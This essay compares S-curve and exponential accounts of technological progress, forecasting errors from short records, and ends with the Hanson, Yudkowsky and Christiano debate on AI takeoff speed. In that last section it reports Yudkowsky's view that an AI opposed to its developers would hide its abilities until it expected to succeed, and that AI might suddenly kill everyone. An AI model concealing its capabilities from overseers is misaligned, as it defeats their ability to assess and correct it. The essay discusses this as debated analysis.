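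Dating Sempere's 12 big jumps by the arrival of a new method gives a result much more like AI Impacts'. His notes connect ten of the jumps with something new, including a rocket nozzle, a type of transistor and a system of car production. The exceptions are petroleum and radar, for which he describes rapid growth without naming a single new method. Ten of 12 is a generous count, because it relies on as loose a definition of "new method" as AI Impacts' seven of ten.

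Like AI Impacts' collection, Sempere's sample includes new methods that arrived without a jump. He judged that the internal combustion engine and the telephone probably had no discontinuities, despite the arrival of the jet engine and the automatic switchboard. Several new types of chromatography also appeared without a clear jump. Sempere did not count the new methods in each field, so his data can't show how likely a new method is to produce a jump.

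## Whether industry performance records follow S-curves

Jumps can come early in an S-curve only if progress follows one. Sempere judged most of his 50 technologies from written histories, which can't show what shape their progress took. Researchers who have measured performance year by year disagree about the shape. Those who compare rival technologies mostly found steps and plateaus, while those who track the costs of whole industries mostly found steady exponential improvement.

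### Steps and plateaus

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Performance tended to stand still for long periods and then improve sharply, which contradicted a single S-curve. Some rival technologies' performance curves crossed more than once or never, whereas in the textbook account a new technology's S-curve starts below the old one's, crosses it once and ends above it. Sood and Tellis thought this account rested on scattered evidence and some circular definitions.

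In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which treats progress as sudden steps with waits between them. They compared it with eight other models, including Moore's law and two S-shaped curves, Bass's and Gompertz's. Their data cover 25 technologies in six markets and 804 technology-years, or about 32 years for the average technology. In each market, Moore's law failed for at least one technology, and so did Kryder's law, a similar rule about the density of data on hard disks.

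These steps are not necessarily jumps in AI Impacts' sense. Suppose printer resolution has followed the same pattern for decades, staying flat for nine years and rising by 60% in the tenth. Its average growth is about 4.8% a year, so each step delivers the ten years of progress expected since the last one, and the discontinuity is zero.

Plateaus also make it hard to tell where a technology is on its curve. An S-curve has one flat stretch at the bottom and one at the top, but a technology that improves in steps may have half a dozen. Someone who sees only the latest plateau can't know whether the technology is near its limit or about to improve again.

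### Disk drives and premature limits

Engineers and managers face this problem when they decide whether to abandon an old technology. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), the business scholar Clayton Christensen studied it in the disk-drive industry. He found that individual components improved along S-curves, but that the flattening at the top was specific to each firm, as *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* also notes. Some firms got far more performance out of a conventional component than others.

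Christensen argued that a forecast of maturity could cause a component's performance to flatten. A firm that believes a component is near its limit moves its engineers to the replacement, and the old component then stops improving for lack of engineering effort. The firms that switched aggressively to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones.

A wrong estimate of a technology's limit can make an early position on the S-curve look late. If a component performs at 90 units and its makers believe the limit is 100, they will place it near the end of its curve. If a rival later reaches 400 with the same technology, the component was less than a quarter of the way to the limit.

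Christensen's evidence comes from one industry, but *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites a similar case. Henderson (1995) found that progress in optical photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on chips, flattened only temporarily. Technologies may still have real physical limits, but both cases show that a slowdown in the data is weak evidence that a technology has reached one.

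### Exponential improvement across whole industries

Flattening is harder to find across whole industries. Nagy and colleagues studied 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and hardware, and found that many besides computers, such as beer production, improved exponentially, though more slowly. They disagreed with Bill Gates, who said in 2010 that exponential improvement was rare and that computers had spoiled people into expecting it.

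Nagy and colleagues compared the laws of progress by fitting each one to the data available up to a past date, predicting later costs and measuring the errors, 37,745 in all. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Lafond and colleagues later also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's, and the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction.

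However, Nagy and colleagues compared only laws without a ceiling, so their results don't show whether an S-curve would have done better. The exponential fits also ranged from very good to rather poor. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) allowed for such irregularity by modelling the cost of each of 53 technologies as a random walk around an exponential decline.

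Short records make it hard to distinguish an S-curve from an exponential. The records in Nagy and colleagues' database span 10 to 39 years. A technology following a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of 20% a year takes about 12 years to go from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and its growth rate falls only from 19.8% to 18% in that time. With any noise in the data, an exponential would fit about as well. A 39-year record starting from the same 1% would reach 96% of the ceiling and show the slowdown clearly, but a slower technology could still look exponential after 39 years.

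*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* argues that short segments of a noisy exponential can be mistaken for S-curves, and that the resemblance disappears over a longer period. A few lucky years followed by a few unlucky ones are enough to produce a steep middle and a flat top. The paper cites Farmer and Lafond's analysis in support and notes that most older studies describing S-curves did not cover long periods.

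Nagy and colleagues also mention evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods. This is even further from an S-curve approaching a ceiling.

### Rates estimated from patents

Researchers have reliable performance measurements for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee tried to cover almost everything else. They started with about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, each labeled under both an American and an international classification system. They treated an overlap between two classes as a technology if it contained at least 100 patents and more than chance would produce. The overlap between two classes for combustion engines held more than 20,000 patents. Image projectors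 and electrical switchboards shared only two, fewer than the roughly nine expected by chance.

This gave 1,757 technologies, covering 97% of the patents. For each one, the researchers calculated how central its patents were in the network of citations. A central patent lies on many of the chains of citations that link earlier inventions to later ones. In the technologies with measured performance, faster improvement went with more central patents, so the researchers fitted an equation of the form

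ln k = a + b·X

where k is the yearly rate of improvement and X is the average centrality of the technology's patents. They then used it to estimate the rate for every technology. The slowest was mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9% a year, which doubles performance in about 37 years. The fastest was network management for client-server applications, at 228.8%, which means that performance more than triples every year. Most of the fastest technologies were software.

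The estimates for software are the least certain, because researchers have rarely measured performance in that field. The highest estimated rate is also far above 65% a year, the top of the measured range in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*. In earlier work, a closely related measure of centrality correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained even among the technologies used to fit the equation.

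More importantly for the S-curve, this method assumes exponential improvement. It assigns each technology a single rate for the whole period, so it can't detect a plateau, a slowdown or a jump. Evidence that progress is exponential has to come from the roughly 30 technologies with direct measurements. For a technology that nobody has measured, the method still gives forecasters a plausible pace of improvement, which they can use to judge roughly how large an advance would have to be to stand out.

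### How S-curves can produce an exponential record

A run of S-curves can produce a nearly exponential record if new methods arrive regularly and each has a higher ceiling than the last. Suppose that a new method arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times higher. If method 0 has a ceiling of 1, the performance of method i in year t is

yᵢ(t) = 10^i / (1 + e^(−0.5·(t − 10i)))

Each method reaches half its ceiling ten years after the one before it. It improves by about 65% a year at first, then slows and levels off. The record across all methods is the highest of these curves at any time. This record rises exactly tenfold every ten years, an average of 26% a year, even though every method eventually stops improving.

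Within each decade the record still speeds up and slows down. It grows by only 5% in the last full year before a new method takes over, and by 53% in the first full year afterwards. Measurements taken every ten years would show a perfect exponential, while measurements covering only five years might show an S-curve. The record never jumps, because even its fastest year brings less than two years of progress at the average rate.

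Industry data may be even smoother, because an industry's average cost often combines products that use different methods. If one adds the curves together instead of taking the best one, growth stays between about 20% and 32% a year.

Singh and colleagues use long-run trends in the best performance across an entire field, and they deliberately leave out the curves of individual firms, components and product generations. Those narrower curves can flatten even if the field's record never does. This could explain why Christensen found S-curves for components while disk storage as a whole improved exponentially.

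The example works neatly because the new methods arrive at equal intervals and each raises the ceiling by the same multiple. If they arrived irregularly, the record would have long plateaus and uneven steps, much like those Sood and Tellis found. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but stacked S-curves don't explain why new methods would arrive so regularly in some industries.

The example also treats each method as independent. Real technologies can help or hinder one another, and models that include these effects may predict better than either shape alone. Ecologists use Lotka–Volterra models for species that affect each other's growth. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of ways to extrapolate trends, describes a comparison in which such a model predicted more accurately than logistic curves or Moore's law. The comparison drew partly on an aircraft reference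 work.

In the stacked example, a new method takes the record when it reaches about 9% of its own ceiling, after years of growing at close to its fastest percentage rate. A forecaster watching the record therefore first sees the method when it is still far below its ceiling, but after most of its early percentage growth is over.

### Improvement before the first sale

Another reason industry records miss this early growth is that they usually begin when the product goes on sale. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they had at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, so their data omit any earlier work in laboratories.

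Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was producing them commercially. They traced the gains to deliberate research that created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller.

Wright's law is hard to apply to Funk and Magee's cases. If cumulative production means commercial output, it stays at zero, so there are no doublings to count. Counting prototypes instead would make the result depend on what counts as a unit. Ayres and a co-author proposed in 1992 that cumulative production is partly a proxy for total effort, and the cases fit better with that view.

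The missing years can also make a technology look older or younger than it is. Suppose a laboratory doubles a device's performance every two years for 20 years before the first sale, a roughly thousandfold improvement. A record that starts with the first sale omits all of that improvement, and the twenty-first year appears as the first. A jump in that year would look early, and a jump in the laboratory's third year would not appear at all.

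Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their 13 cases do not show that fast progress before sale is typical. Many other laboratory devices hardly improved for decades, and those would support Foster's claim that progress starts slowly. The cases do show that a sales record is not enough to determine which pattern is more common.

### Breakthroughs in patents without jumps in performance

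Another way to study sudden change is to look for breaks in knowledge. Researchers usually identify these by judgement, which makes their lists hard to reproduce. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, tried to replace judgement with a calculation. They tested five scores for ranking the patents in a field, and the best was

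score = P × m / (1 + c + m)

P, the patent's persistence, measures how much of its knowledge survives in later patents. Here m is the number of main lines of development that meet at the patent, and c is the number of earlier patents in the field that it cites. A patent with a persistence of 0.9 that joins two lines and cites three earlier patents scores 0.3. If it cited 17, it would score only 0.09. Citations lower the score because a patent that cites many others will touch several lines by accident.

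Park and Magee first tested the scores on artificial networks of 600 to 30,000 patents. In each network, they planted a breakthrough patent that joined two unrelated bodies of knowledge. The best-performing score ranked this patent in the top three in 96% to 99% of runs. They concede that this was somewhat expected, because patents score higher when they have the features that Park and Magee built into the breakthrough.

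The harder test used more than 33,000 real patents on magnetic data storage. In the late 1990s, the industry switched to hard-disk read heads based on giant magnetoresistance, an effect discovered in 1988. Historians of the field regard three patents as central to this change, and the score ranked them second, fifth and eleventh. A different score, which looked for important patents unconnected to earlier important ones, put none of the three in its top 15. In this field at least, the breakthrough combined existing lines of knowledge.

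This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only one field and three patents that experts had already chosen. The score also depends on later patents, so forecasters can't use it to identify breakthroughs until years afterwards.

The same case shows how a break in knowledge can have only a modest effect on performance. The old heads supported up to 3.3 gigabits per square inch and the new ones more than 10. Storage density was already growing by about 35% a year, so going from 3.3 to 10 amounted to less than four years of progress, too little for even a moderate discontinuity. However, the growth rate rose clearly in the mid-1990s.

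Park and Magee go further and claim that no known results show statistically reliable discontinuities in performance. They were responding to earlier researchers, such as Tushman and Anderson, who had listed discontinuities in industries including cement, glass, airlines and microcomputers. They argue that a large improvement between two data points is unsurprising if the field improves quickly and the measurements in between are missing. Some researchers had also defined a breakthrough partly by a five- to tenfold gain in performance. A field that improves 35% a year makes a fivefold gain in little more than five years without any breakthrough, while one that improves 3% a year takes 54 years.

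AI Impacts' ten large robust events, most of which it published later, challenge this claim, though less than they seem to. AI Impacts used judgement rather than a statistical test to decide what was robust, and several of its jumps came from records with an entry requirement, such as crossing the Atlantic. Park and Magee were discussing steady measures of performance within one technological field. The jump to nuclear weapons is still hard to dismiss as a gap in the data, because they were thousands of times as powerful by weight as earlier explosives.

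### Step size and age

The easiest way to test whether jumps come early is to measure how the size of a technology's steps changes as it ages. The closest evidence is in the 2012 study by Sood and colleagues, which found that technologies with several earlier steps tended to have smaller steps and shorter waits between them, as did technologies that entered a market later.

This appears to support early jumps, and it fits the search models in which each new record is a smaller percentage improvement, but there are several reasons for caution. The number of steps is a poor measure of a technology's age, because a fast-moving technology can take many steps while still young. Technologies with long average waits kept making large steps, contrary to the general tendency. Steps were also smaller, and waits longer, where there were more competitors.

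Shorter waits between steps can also offset smaller steps. A technology that improves by 50% after ten years has improved by about 4.1% a year. If it later improves by 10% every two years, it improves by about 4.9% a year, which is slightly faster even though each step is much smaller. The 50% step would look more dramatic, but it would be a jump only if the trend before it had been slower.

None of these studies tests whether discontinuities, measured in years of earlier progress, become smaller or rarer as a technology ages, and their datasets are too small to test it well. At AI Impacts' average rate of 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, the 804 technology-years in the 2012 study would contain about 0.8 of them. Nagy and colleagues' 62 technologies would contain at most 2.4, even if every record ran for the full 39 years. The true numbers are probably lower, because AI Impacts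 chose trends that seemed likely to jump. Finding no jumps in either dataset would therefore be weak evidence about whether jumps come early.

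## Forecasts made from the first part of a curve

A technology's early years can bring more surprises than its later ones even if its progress never jumps. An advance is surprising when it departs from the expected trend, and early on forecasters have few data points for estimating that trend. They also can't tell from those points where the curve will level off.

### How a short record increases errors

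Farmer and Lafond's random walk gives a way to calculate the size of this effect. In the model, the cost of a technology changes each year by a fixed average amount plus random noise:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change in yₜ (negative when cost is falling), and nₜ is that year's noise, whose standard deviation is K. Noise has permanent effects. If a lucky year cuts cost by an extra 10%, all later changes start from the lower cost.

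The forecast starts from the latest cost and assumes it will keep changing by the past yearly average. That average is the last value minus the first, divided by m, the number of years between them. An unusual value at either end of a short record can therefore distort the trend.

A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong because new noise builds up, and because the error in the estimated trend is repeated every year. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

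(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the bracket, τ, comes from new noise, which no amount of past data can remove. The second, τ²/m, comes from the error in the trend. The fraction in front allows for the forecaster's uncertainty about K, and the formula works only if m is greater than 3.

For a ten-year forecast, the formula gives the results below. The last column assumes K is 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules.

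| Past yearly steps | Squared error, using estimated K | Squared error, using true K | Typical error in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 30 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 10 | 26 | 20 | Factor of 2.0 |
| 20 | 17 | 15 | Factor of 1.8 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 12 | Factor of 1.7 |

When a forecaster has five steps of data instead of fifty, the squared error is two and a half times as large, but the ratio of that error to what the forecaster expected is nearly five times as large. The ratio grows more because a short record may happen to show little noise, which makes the forecaster too confident. Early surprises therefore come partly from misjudging the trend and partly from misjudging how much noise to expect.

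The effect is much weaker for short forecasts. For forecasts one year ahead, the squared error using the true K is 1.2 with five past steps and 1.02 with fifty. Under this model, early surprises should therefore show up mainly in long-range forecasts.

A short record can also create a false jump. Solar module costs fell by about 10% a year on average. With K at 0.15, an estimate of that trend from five steps has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so a forecaster could easily estimate 3.3% a year. If the cost then falls by a third in one unusually good year, that is about four years of progress at the true average rate, which puts the technology three years ahead of trend. At the estimated rate, it is about 12 years of progress, or 11 years ahead, and would count as a moderate discontinuity under AI Impacts' formula. An estimate that is too high can hide a real jump.

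### How the formula performed on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. For various past dates, they used the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

The formula assumes that each year's noise is independent, but in the data good years tended to follow good years and bad years tended to follow bad. When Farmer and Lafond added this correlation, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon. They chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors, so the match is not an independent test. Averaging the correlations measured in the individual technologies gave a much lower value, which did not fit the errors as well. For a ten-year forecast, their corrected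 formula gives a squared error of roughly 100 with five past steps and 23 with fifty, though the formula is only approximate for short records.

Forecast errors fell roughly as the model predicts when Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past steps from 4 to 16. This is the most direct evidence that short records cause surprises. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test more than 16 steps.

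A forecast is less certain when the record behind it is short. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules to estimate a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If they had estimated the same average rate and noise from only five yearly changes, their method would have given a chance of 15% to 20%.

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that very large forecast errors were more common than the model allows, as they would be if costs occasionally moved in enormous steps. The trends of some technologies did change abruptly. The test includes the resulting errors, which were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

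However, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the start of a technology's history can't know whether its cost will fall. Nuclear electricity was one of the 13. Its cost generally rose, and for several decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

Technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs. The yearly noise was about 0.02 for American milk, whose cost fell by 2% a year, and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, whose cost more than halved each year on average. For a ten-year forecast from five past steps, the formula without correlation gives a typical error of about 12% for milk and a factor of more than 90 for sequencing. Long-range forecasts are therefore worst for new, rapidly improving fields, where the record is short and the noise is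 high.

### Two ceilings that look the same

The random walk has no ceiling, so it leaves out the main problem in fitting an S-curve, which is estimating the ceiling. Suppose two technologies follow logistic curves. Both start at 1 unit with a growth rate (r) of 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 units and the other 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
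| 8 | 52 | 54 |
| 12 | 288 | 388 |
| 16 | 749 | 2,297 |
| 20 | 957 | 6,878 |

At year 8, a tenfold difference in the ceiling makes only a 5% difference in performance. If both technologies were as noisy as solar modules, each would typically have drifted from its curve by a factor of about 1.5 by then, which would hide the gap. Even at year 12, the 35% gap is smaller than the typical drift.

The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, r. If the second technology had an r of 0.494 a year instead of 0.5, it would be at 52 units in year 8, the same as the first. It would still reach about 2,130 units in year 16, almost three times as many as the first.

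The claim that a field is about to take off because it is still near the bottom of its S-curve depends on an assumption about the ceiling. Between years 8 and 16, the first technology improves 14-fold and the second 42-fold, while an exponential with no ceiling would improve 55-fold. The record up to year 8 gives little reason to expect any one of these outcomes over the others.

Claims of an imminent plateau have the same weakness. In a logistic curve, the ceiling can be calculated from the current growth rate g:

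K = y/(1 − g/r)

In this equation, K is again the ceiling. At year 8, the second technology performs at 54 units and grows at a rate of about 0.497. If an ordinary bad year lowers its measured growth to 0.35, the equation gives a ceiling of 180 instead of 10,000. If an ordinary good year raises growth above 0.5, the equation gives no meaningful ceiling. Using many years of data helps, but the ceiling remains hard to estimate until growth has slowed by much more than the usual noise.

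Forecasters can avoid this problem if they know the ceiling from other evidence. A country's population, for example, limits how many people can adopt a product. Limits on performance are harder to establish. For example, a ceramic was found to superconduct above the supposed limit of 30 K. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) notes that most technologies go through a series of S-curves. Even the correct ceiling for the current method may therefore be too low for the field as a whole.

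### Fitted ceilings and the latest data point

Forecasters have run into this problem with the Bass model, in which people adopt a product independently or by imitating others. According to Communications of the ACM, managers can measure the model's parameters from initial sales and so estimate the final size of the market. But managers should be wary of this estimate. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) report that it is often close to the number of people who had already adopted by the last date in the data. They also report that the estimated strength of imitation tends to fall as researchers add later data.

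A fitted curve may therefore suggest that a market is nearly full only because the data stop there. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* adds that the estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on whether the adoption curve is skewed. So a forecaster can't correct the problem by always raising the ceiling a fixed percentage.

The reported margins of error don't solve the problem either. In *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, Boswijk and Franses (2005) found in simulations that two standard ways of fitting the model make its estimates look far more precise than they are. They found the same kind of bias in twelve data sets on the spread of compact discs.

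Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted logistic curves to the world's installed solar and wind capacity up to 2015 and concluded that the two together would level off at 1,600 to 1,800 gigawatts (GW) around 2030. For solar alone, the fitted ceiling was 314 to 397 GW, compared with 229 GW already installed. When they added five years of industry forecasts to the data, the solar ceiling more than doubled, to between 665 and 851 GW, which makes the estimate of little use for predicting a plateau.

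Their own data also conflict with the first solar fit. It puts the curve's midpoint in 2013 or 2014, after which yearly additions should shrink, but the world added about 38 GW in 2013, 40 GW in 2014 and 51 GW in 2015.

Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, identified two problems with the method. Fitting a curve to the raw figures gives most of the weight to the last few years, when capacity is largest, so random variation in those years can determine the estimated ceiling. Variations in growth also persisted for about four years in the wind data, so 19 yearly changes contained only about five independent pieces of evidence. The same kind of correlation doubled Farmer and Lafond's errors.

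Rypdal then fitted curves to the logarithm of solar power consumption, using ceilings from 550 to 1,000,000 terawatt-hours. The fit kept improving as the ceiling rose, and the data could not rule out exponential growth. He still thought it more likely that growth would slow gradually without reaching a fixed limit, and his preferred curve fitted the previous decade very well.

Logistic forecasts can work once growth has started to slow. Hansen and colleagues report that fits to data from before 1985 would have predicted the eventual ceilings of European hydropower and world nuclear capacity to within 20%. By 1985, hydropower had reached about 85% of its ceiling and nuclear power about two thirds, so this success is consistent with the two-ceilings example. The test was also favourable, because Hansen and colleagues chose technologies they knew had levelled off.

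### Internet users: too few and too many

Early forecasts of internet use differed widely. In the mid-1990s, the market research company Forrester Research predicted 34.9 million users worldwide by 1998. According to Elon University's archive of early predictions, a journalist later listed this among the five worst internet predictions because such forecasts had consistently been too low. The archive also includes a 1995 forecast by Richard Civille, who directed a non-profit for civic networking. He started with 29.9 million users of networked information services, applied a growth rate of about 81% a year, and got 96.9 million within two years. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because Civille's starting figure covered anyone who used such services at home or at work.

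A decade later, Modis (2005) argued in *The end of the internet rush* that the internet's boom years were over. He saw growth slowing everywhere, with 68% of people online in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He thought the rest of the world would have to wait a couple of decades for significant growth.

He was roughly right about rich countries. American use reached 81% in 2012, according to International Telecommunication Union data reported by Asymco (2014), a technology analysis site. That was a gain of only 13 percentage points in about seven years. In high-income countries as a group, rapid growth ended around 2007, when more than 65% of people were online, according to Communications of the ACM.

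Modis's forecast for the rest of the world failed quickly. Asymco's *On the future of the Internet and everything* (2014) puts internet use at 35% of the world's population at the end of 2012. North America and Western Europe had only 11% of that population. Even if everyone in those two regions was online, at least 27% of people elsewhere must have been online too, more than three times the share that Modis reported in 2005.

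The difference fits the logistic example. Modis could see the curve bend in places where most people were already online, but in places where only 8% were online, a temporary slowdown looked much like a plateau. Two decades later, APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, still says only that much of the internet is "probably already" in the saturation phase (*Life on the Internet adoption curve*, 2026).

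### Solar costs and limits that were too strict

A forecaster with a long record can still do badly by assuming a limit that doesn't exist. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared the actual cost of solar power with projections from models that inform climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year.

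Over ten years, the average projected rate of decline reduces cost by 23%, and the actual rate reduces it by 80%. Even a decline of 6% a year would have reduced it by only 46%. The International Energy Agency's projections were also consistently too high. The modellers called these results "projections" to signal that they were not meant as forecasts, but Way and colleagues note that the results influenced policy anyway.

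A short record can't explain errors this large. Solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980, and extending that trend would have predicted a fall of nearly two thirds. But many of the models assumed floor costs, levels below which cost could never fall. A floor on cost works like a ceiling on performance. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors.

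The modellers added limits to keep their models from projecting solar construction faster than seems physically or socially possible. In many of the models, cheaper solar power leads to more building, which makes it cheaper still under Wright's law. But the limits all made projected costs higher and projected deployment slower.

Experts may also be reluctant to predict rapid change. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar had fallen that fast. He also warned that prices might eventually reach a real lower limit. A shortage of polysilicon, a material used in solar panels, had pushed prices up slightly in early 2021.

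Way and colleagues instead used a version of Wright's law that includes random noise. When they tested it on past data for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within its 95% ranges, which narrowed as the records grew longer. It was less accurate for electrolysers (devices that make hydrogen from water), whose record was short and volatile, but its ranges were wide enough to reflect this.

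In these tests, Way and colleagues supplied the amount of each technology that people later built, which real forecasters can't know in advance. But a forecast published in 2010, without that advantage, used a simpler version of Wright's law to predict 2020 solar costs and was far more accurate than any of the model or agency projections of the time.

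## The argument over whether transformative AI would arrive by a jump

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, debated how quickly AI would transform the world. Hanson expected decades of gradual change, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few hours to a few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up the case for gradual change. Both sides cite the history of technology, but they disagree about which cases resemble AI.

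### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, so someone will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI could still transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists. He expects weaker systems to have changed the world radically by then.

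He turned this into a test that counts takeoff as "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than any growth on record.

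Christiano's view draws heavily on economic history. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, then 20 or more. No doubling took less than a third as long as the one before. A fast takeoff would break this pattern, because a one-year doubling would follow one that took more than four years. But the estimates for early centuries are too rough to rule out sudden changes, and growth has not sped up since the 1970s.

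The test measures how fast the economy accelerates, not whether AI's abilities jump. Suppose total output is the sum of AI output and human output, and human output grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI produces nearly as much as humans do. By then the total has grown 2.2-fold in four years, so takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 12% as much as humans do, and the total has grown by 26% in the previous four years. That counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output has followed a smooth exponential.

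### Optimisation and investment

Christiano also argues that progress is smoother when many people are trying to improve the thing being measured. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, a company that cares about the product will probably have made it already. Features that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly.

Yudkowsky cites as a jump DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which was far better than earlier programs. Christiano replied that too few people had been interested in computer Go to make the smaller improvements in between. If investors put trillions of dollars into AI, he would expect far fewer cases like AlphaGo.

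AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an economic version of the argument. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose bullets travelled at only 100 metres per second would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to pass 500. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, because explosive power jumped per kilogram but not clearly per dollar.

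AI Impacts' historical trends offer some support, since jumps were more common in single features, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well a product serves its overall purpose. But the atomic bomb shows that heavy funding does not always prevent a jump in performance. Investment can fill the gap between two versions of a technology only if an intermediate version would be useful, and an atomic bomb does not work below a critical mass.

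Investors may also fund a new method before it overtakes the old one, which could bring it into use sooner. In the earlier example of overtaking, each year that a threshold delayed the new method added about 12 years to the jump, so a shorter delay would make the jump smaller. But the investment may also make the new method improve faster. If it improved by 60% a year instead of 30%, each year of delay would add about 23 years, and the delay would have to fall by almost half to keep the jump the same size.

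According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), leading AI companies are now investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. With this much funding, Christiano's argument predicts fewer jumps in AI than in AlphaGo's time, at least in abilities that customers will pay for.

### Precursors that change little

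In his reply to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky agrees that every breakthrough has precursors, but argues that they may have almost no effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical, but this was of little use to anyone. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly at a fifth of the Flyer's speed, and nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

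These examples show that a small technical change can make something possible for the first time. They are weaker evidence that the world changes just as suddenly. The Wright Flyer had little practical effect, and cryptocurrency was still small and hard to use in 2010. In both cases the first working version was itself a precursor to something much more important.

Yudkowsky thinks AI could be different for two reasons. First, regulation can keep useful AI out of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval and manufacturing take months, and self-driving cars need permission to use the roads. World output might therefore stay on trend until an AI can get around such barriers. Second, an AI that wanted to act against its developers would have reason to hide its abilities until it expected to succeed. He mainly expects growth to stay around 5% a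 year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, without the intermediate boom that Christiano predicts.

He also argues that progress can be smooth on some measure while its effects are abrupt. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 might lead to a minor academic paper, while going from 66 to 200 would transform society, although each takes one year.

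Matthew Barnett, a reader of the essay, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Another reader, Gwern, replied that nobody could have used this measure to predict which new abilities would appear or when. Yudkowsky agreed that one can learn little from such trends about the abilities that matter.

Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast other measures, such as AI companies' revenue or the number of jobs AI does, and that Yudkowsky should propose one if he thought these were wrong. This is a fair demand, because an argument that the important changes won't show up in any measure is very hard to test. But Yudkowsky's criticism still applies to many forecasts, since knowing when a model will reach a certain score is of limited use if nobody knows what it will be able to do at that score.

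### The precedent of human evolution

Yudkowsky repeatedly cites the evolution of humans. Animals became gradually more intelligent over about 500 million years, but humans diverged from chimpanzees only about seven million years ago. The same fraction of the time since AI research began in the 1950s is about one year. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase was followed by writing, science and spacecraft.

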